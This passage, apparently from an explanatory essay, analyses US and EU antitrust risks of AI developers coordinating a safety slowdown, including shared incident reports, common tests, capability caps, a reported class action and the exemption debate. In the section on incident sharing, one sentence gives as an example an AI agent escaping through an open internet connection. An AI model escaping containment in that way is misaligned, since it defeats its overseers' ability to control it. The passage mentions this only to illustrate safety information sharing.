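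A court might hesitate to condemn an agreed slowdown outright, because judges usually reserve that treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, and they have seen few about the pace of research. Under the rule of reason, the developers could present evidence in the agreement's defense. They would do better to argue that it makes customers willing to buy AI than to argue that it protects the world from competition.

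### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Developers run the least antitrust risk when they share incident reports. A report that an agent escaped through an open internet connection helps rivals find the same fault and reveals nothing about prices or launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Sharing incident reports would become a problem if they also described future releases or the computing power behind them.

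Developers need some of that information quickly to notice a rival that is racing, but antitrust lawyers prefer old information. Guidance for the health industry, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, treated exchanges of prices and costs as safe only if an outsider collected the data and it was more than three months old. The best closed AI model is about three months ahead of the best open-weight one. An embedded evaluator could partly resolve this conflict by telling rivals only whether a developer had kept its promises, without revealing its schedule.

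A common test is also usually lawful if each developer decides for itself what to do about the result. It lets customers compare products, which helps competition. But established companies may design the test to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipes. They won the vote 394 to 390 but lost the resulting antitrust case in the Supreme Court. If only companies that host their own models could pass a safety test, makers of open-weight models might bring a similar claim.

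The legal risk rises sharply if developers agree not to release a model until it has passed the test, because the agreement restricts what each of them may sell. They could argue that customers buy more when every model on the market is safe. A plaintiff would answer that they could instead publish the test results and let customers choose. That answer is weak if an accident would harm people who bought nothing, but after the engineers' case it is uncertain whether a court would count those people's safety as a benefit.

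Such an agreement would be easier to defend if it set a fixed standard and no minimum delay. A developer that could meet the standard in two weeks could release in two weeks, so developers would still compete to meet it quickly. They would also be safer if they took no action against rivals outside the agreement. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas companies would not supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. Developers could face a similar claim if they persuaded cloud companies not to serve a rival that had failed their test.

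Of the four agreements, a maximum rate of capability growth is the one a court would be most likely to condemn outright, because it is the closest to a quota on output. If developers agreed that their models could gain no more than 10 points a year on some index, a company that could safely gain 20 would still have to hold back, so the limit would restrain competition even where there was no danger. The cap that OpenAI proposed in November would be at less legal risk if it rose as soon as a developer proved its safeguards adequate, because it would then work more like a safety test.

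Even proposing a limit carries some risk, because under a separate law the FTC can act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, whose executives had explained on a call with investors how they would end a price war if their main rival cooperated. A developer's public promise to slow down if the others do has a similar form, though it concerns safety and is usually addressed to governments as well.

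### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that their only claim is under section 1 and that they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

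The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that they also do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

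The complaint's evidence of an agreement is almost entirely public. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and other leaders' replies as the acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The complaint also alleges that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

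The plaintiffs use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have less reason to ask in public whether a safety plan was lawful.

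These statements resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, but the distributors in that case went on to impose the ticket prices. Agreeing with an essay does not mean accepting a limit. Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting embedded evaluators, who do not restrict how fast a company develops its models. The July statement cited in the complaint was a request to the government, and companies may generally lobby together for rules, even ones that would reduce competition. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker still, since Lehane's confirmation did not mention the company. The complaint contains no internal documents, though the plaintiffs could demand emails and minutes if the judge lets the case go ahead.

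Harm to consumers is the weakest part of the case. The plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning they pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have produced. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model that is worth $27 to him, and competition would have made it worth $30. He loses $3 a month. For ten million subscribers, that would be $360 million a year, which the court would triple to more than $1 billion. The fines under New York's safety law are much smaller, so a developer could have more to fear from cooperating on safety than from neglecting it.

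But the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. As Levine notes, they concede in their complaint that the effect has not yet appeared in products. The companies' releases and price cuts that autumn make the claim even harder to prove. To win an order ending the agreement, the plaintiffs need to prove only a threat of future loss, so that part of their case could survive even if they could not prove damages. Their case would also grow stronger if pacing began to work, because subscribers would probably notice a slowdown large enough to reduce the danger.

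By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other subscribers. It had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a waiver covering conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would protect the first two of the four agreements described above, where the companies need little help, while a broad exemption could protect all four.

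The administration answered that this was "moat-digging", repeating the argument that restraint protects the companies already in front. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want an exemption until a law passes. President Trump raised almost the opposite objection to moat-digging when he asked why the companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reports.

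Congress has been divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in September Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

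Many antitrust specialists think existing law is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether safety cooperation needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, said agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety because they have neither the authority nor the expertise. The Chamber did not name the respondents beside their answers, so readers can't tell whether any of them had clients in the industry. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

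This view is persuasive for incident reports and common tests. It is much less useful to developers who want to limit the pace itself, because careful guidance would probably rule that out. One member of the Chamber's panel drew the natural conclusion that the government should regulate AI directly.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues for structuring safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. One way to structure them is for officials to set the agenda, attend every meeting and publish the minutes, which would make it harder for companies to move from discussing accidents to discussing prices. Officials' presence alone would not make an unlawful agreement lawful, though, so the companies would still need some formal protection.

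### Existing routes to protection

American law already offers several kinds of protection, but most of them suit shared research and testing better than a slowdown.

| Route | What it gives developers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan | Customers can still sue |
| FTC advisory opinion | Similar advice from the FTC | The FTC can withdraw it, and customers can still sue |
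| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Judgement under the rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages if participants notify the government | Covers joint research and production, not a general limit on progress |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The government must sponsor and supervise it |
| State regulation | Immunity for restraints that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises | A state must choose to create the scheme |

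A 2004 law extended the protections for joint research to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. If developers set up a testing body, that body would therefore have more protection than the developers.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing supervised talks between competitors. If the president finds a threat to national defence, officials can bring companies together to plan a response. An official must chair the meetings and keep a full transcript, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI, and an administration that sees such a slowdown as an attempt by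 leading companies to keep out rivals is unlikely to try.

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that state immunity covered a California programme that restricted how many raisins growers could sell. A state could in principle supervise a limit on AI progress in the same way, though Congress could override it.

General guidance may also improve, since the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The guidelines were last issued in 2000. The surest protection for a common limit would be a federal law imposing it, because developers would not need to agree with each other to follow it.

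### European Union law

An American exemption would not protect developers that sell in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. Article 101 does allow an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Shared testing could meet those conditions more easily than a limit meant to slow progress. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief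 thinks competition in AI reduces risk, which suggests that developers would struggle to persuade the Commission that less competition would make people safer.
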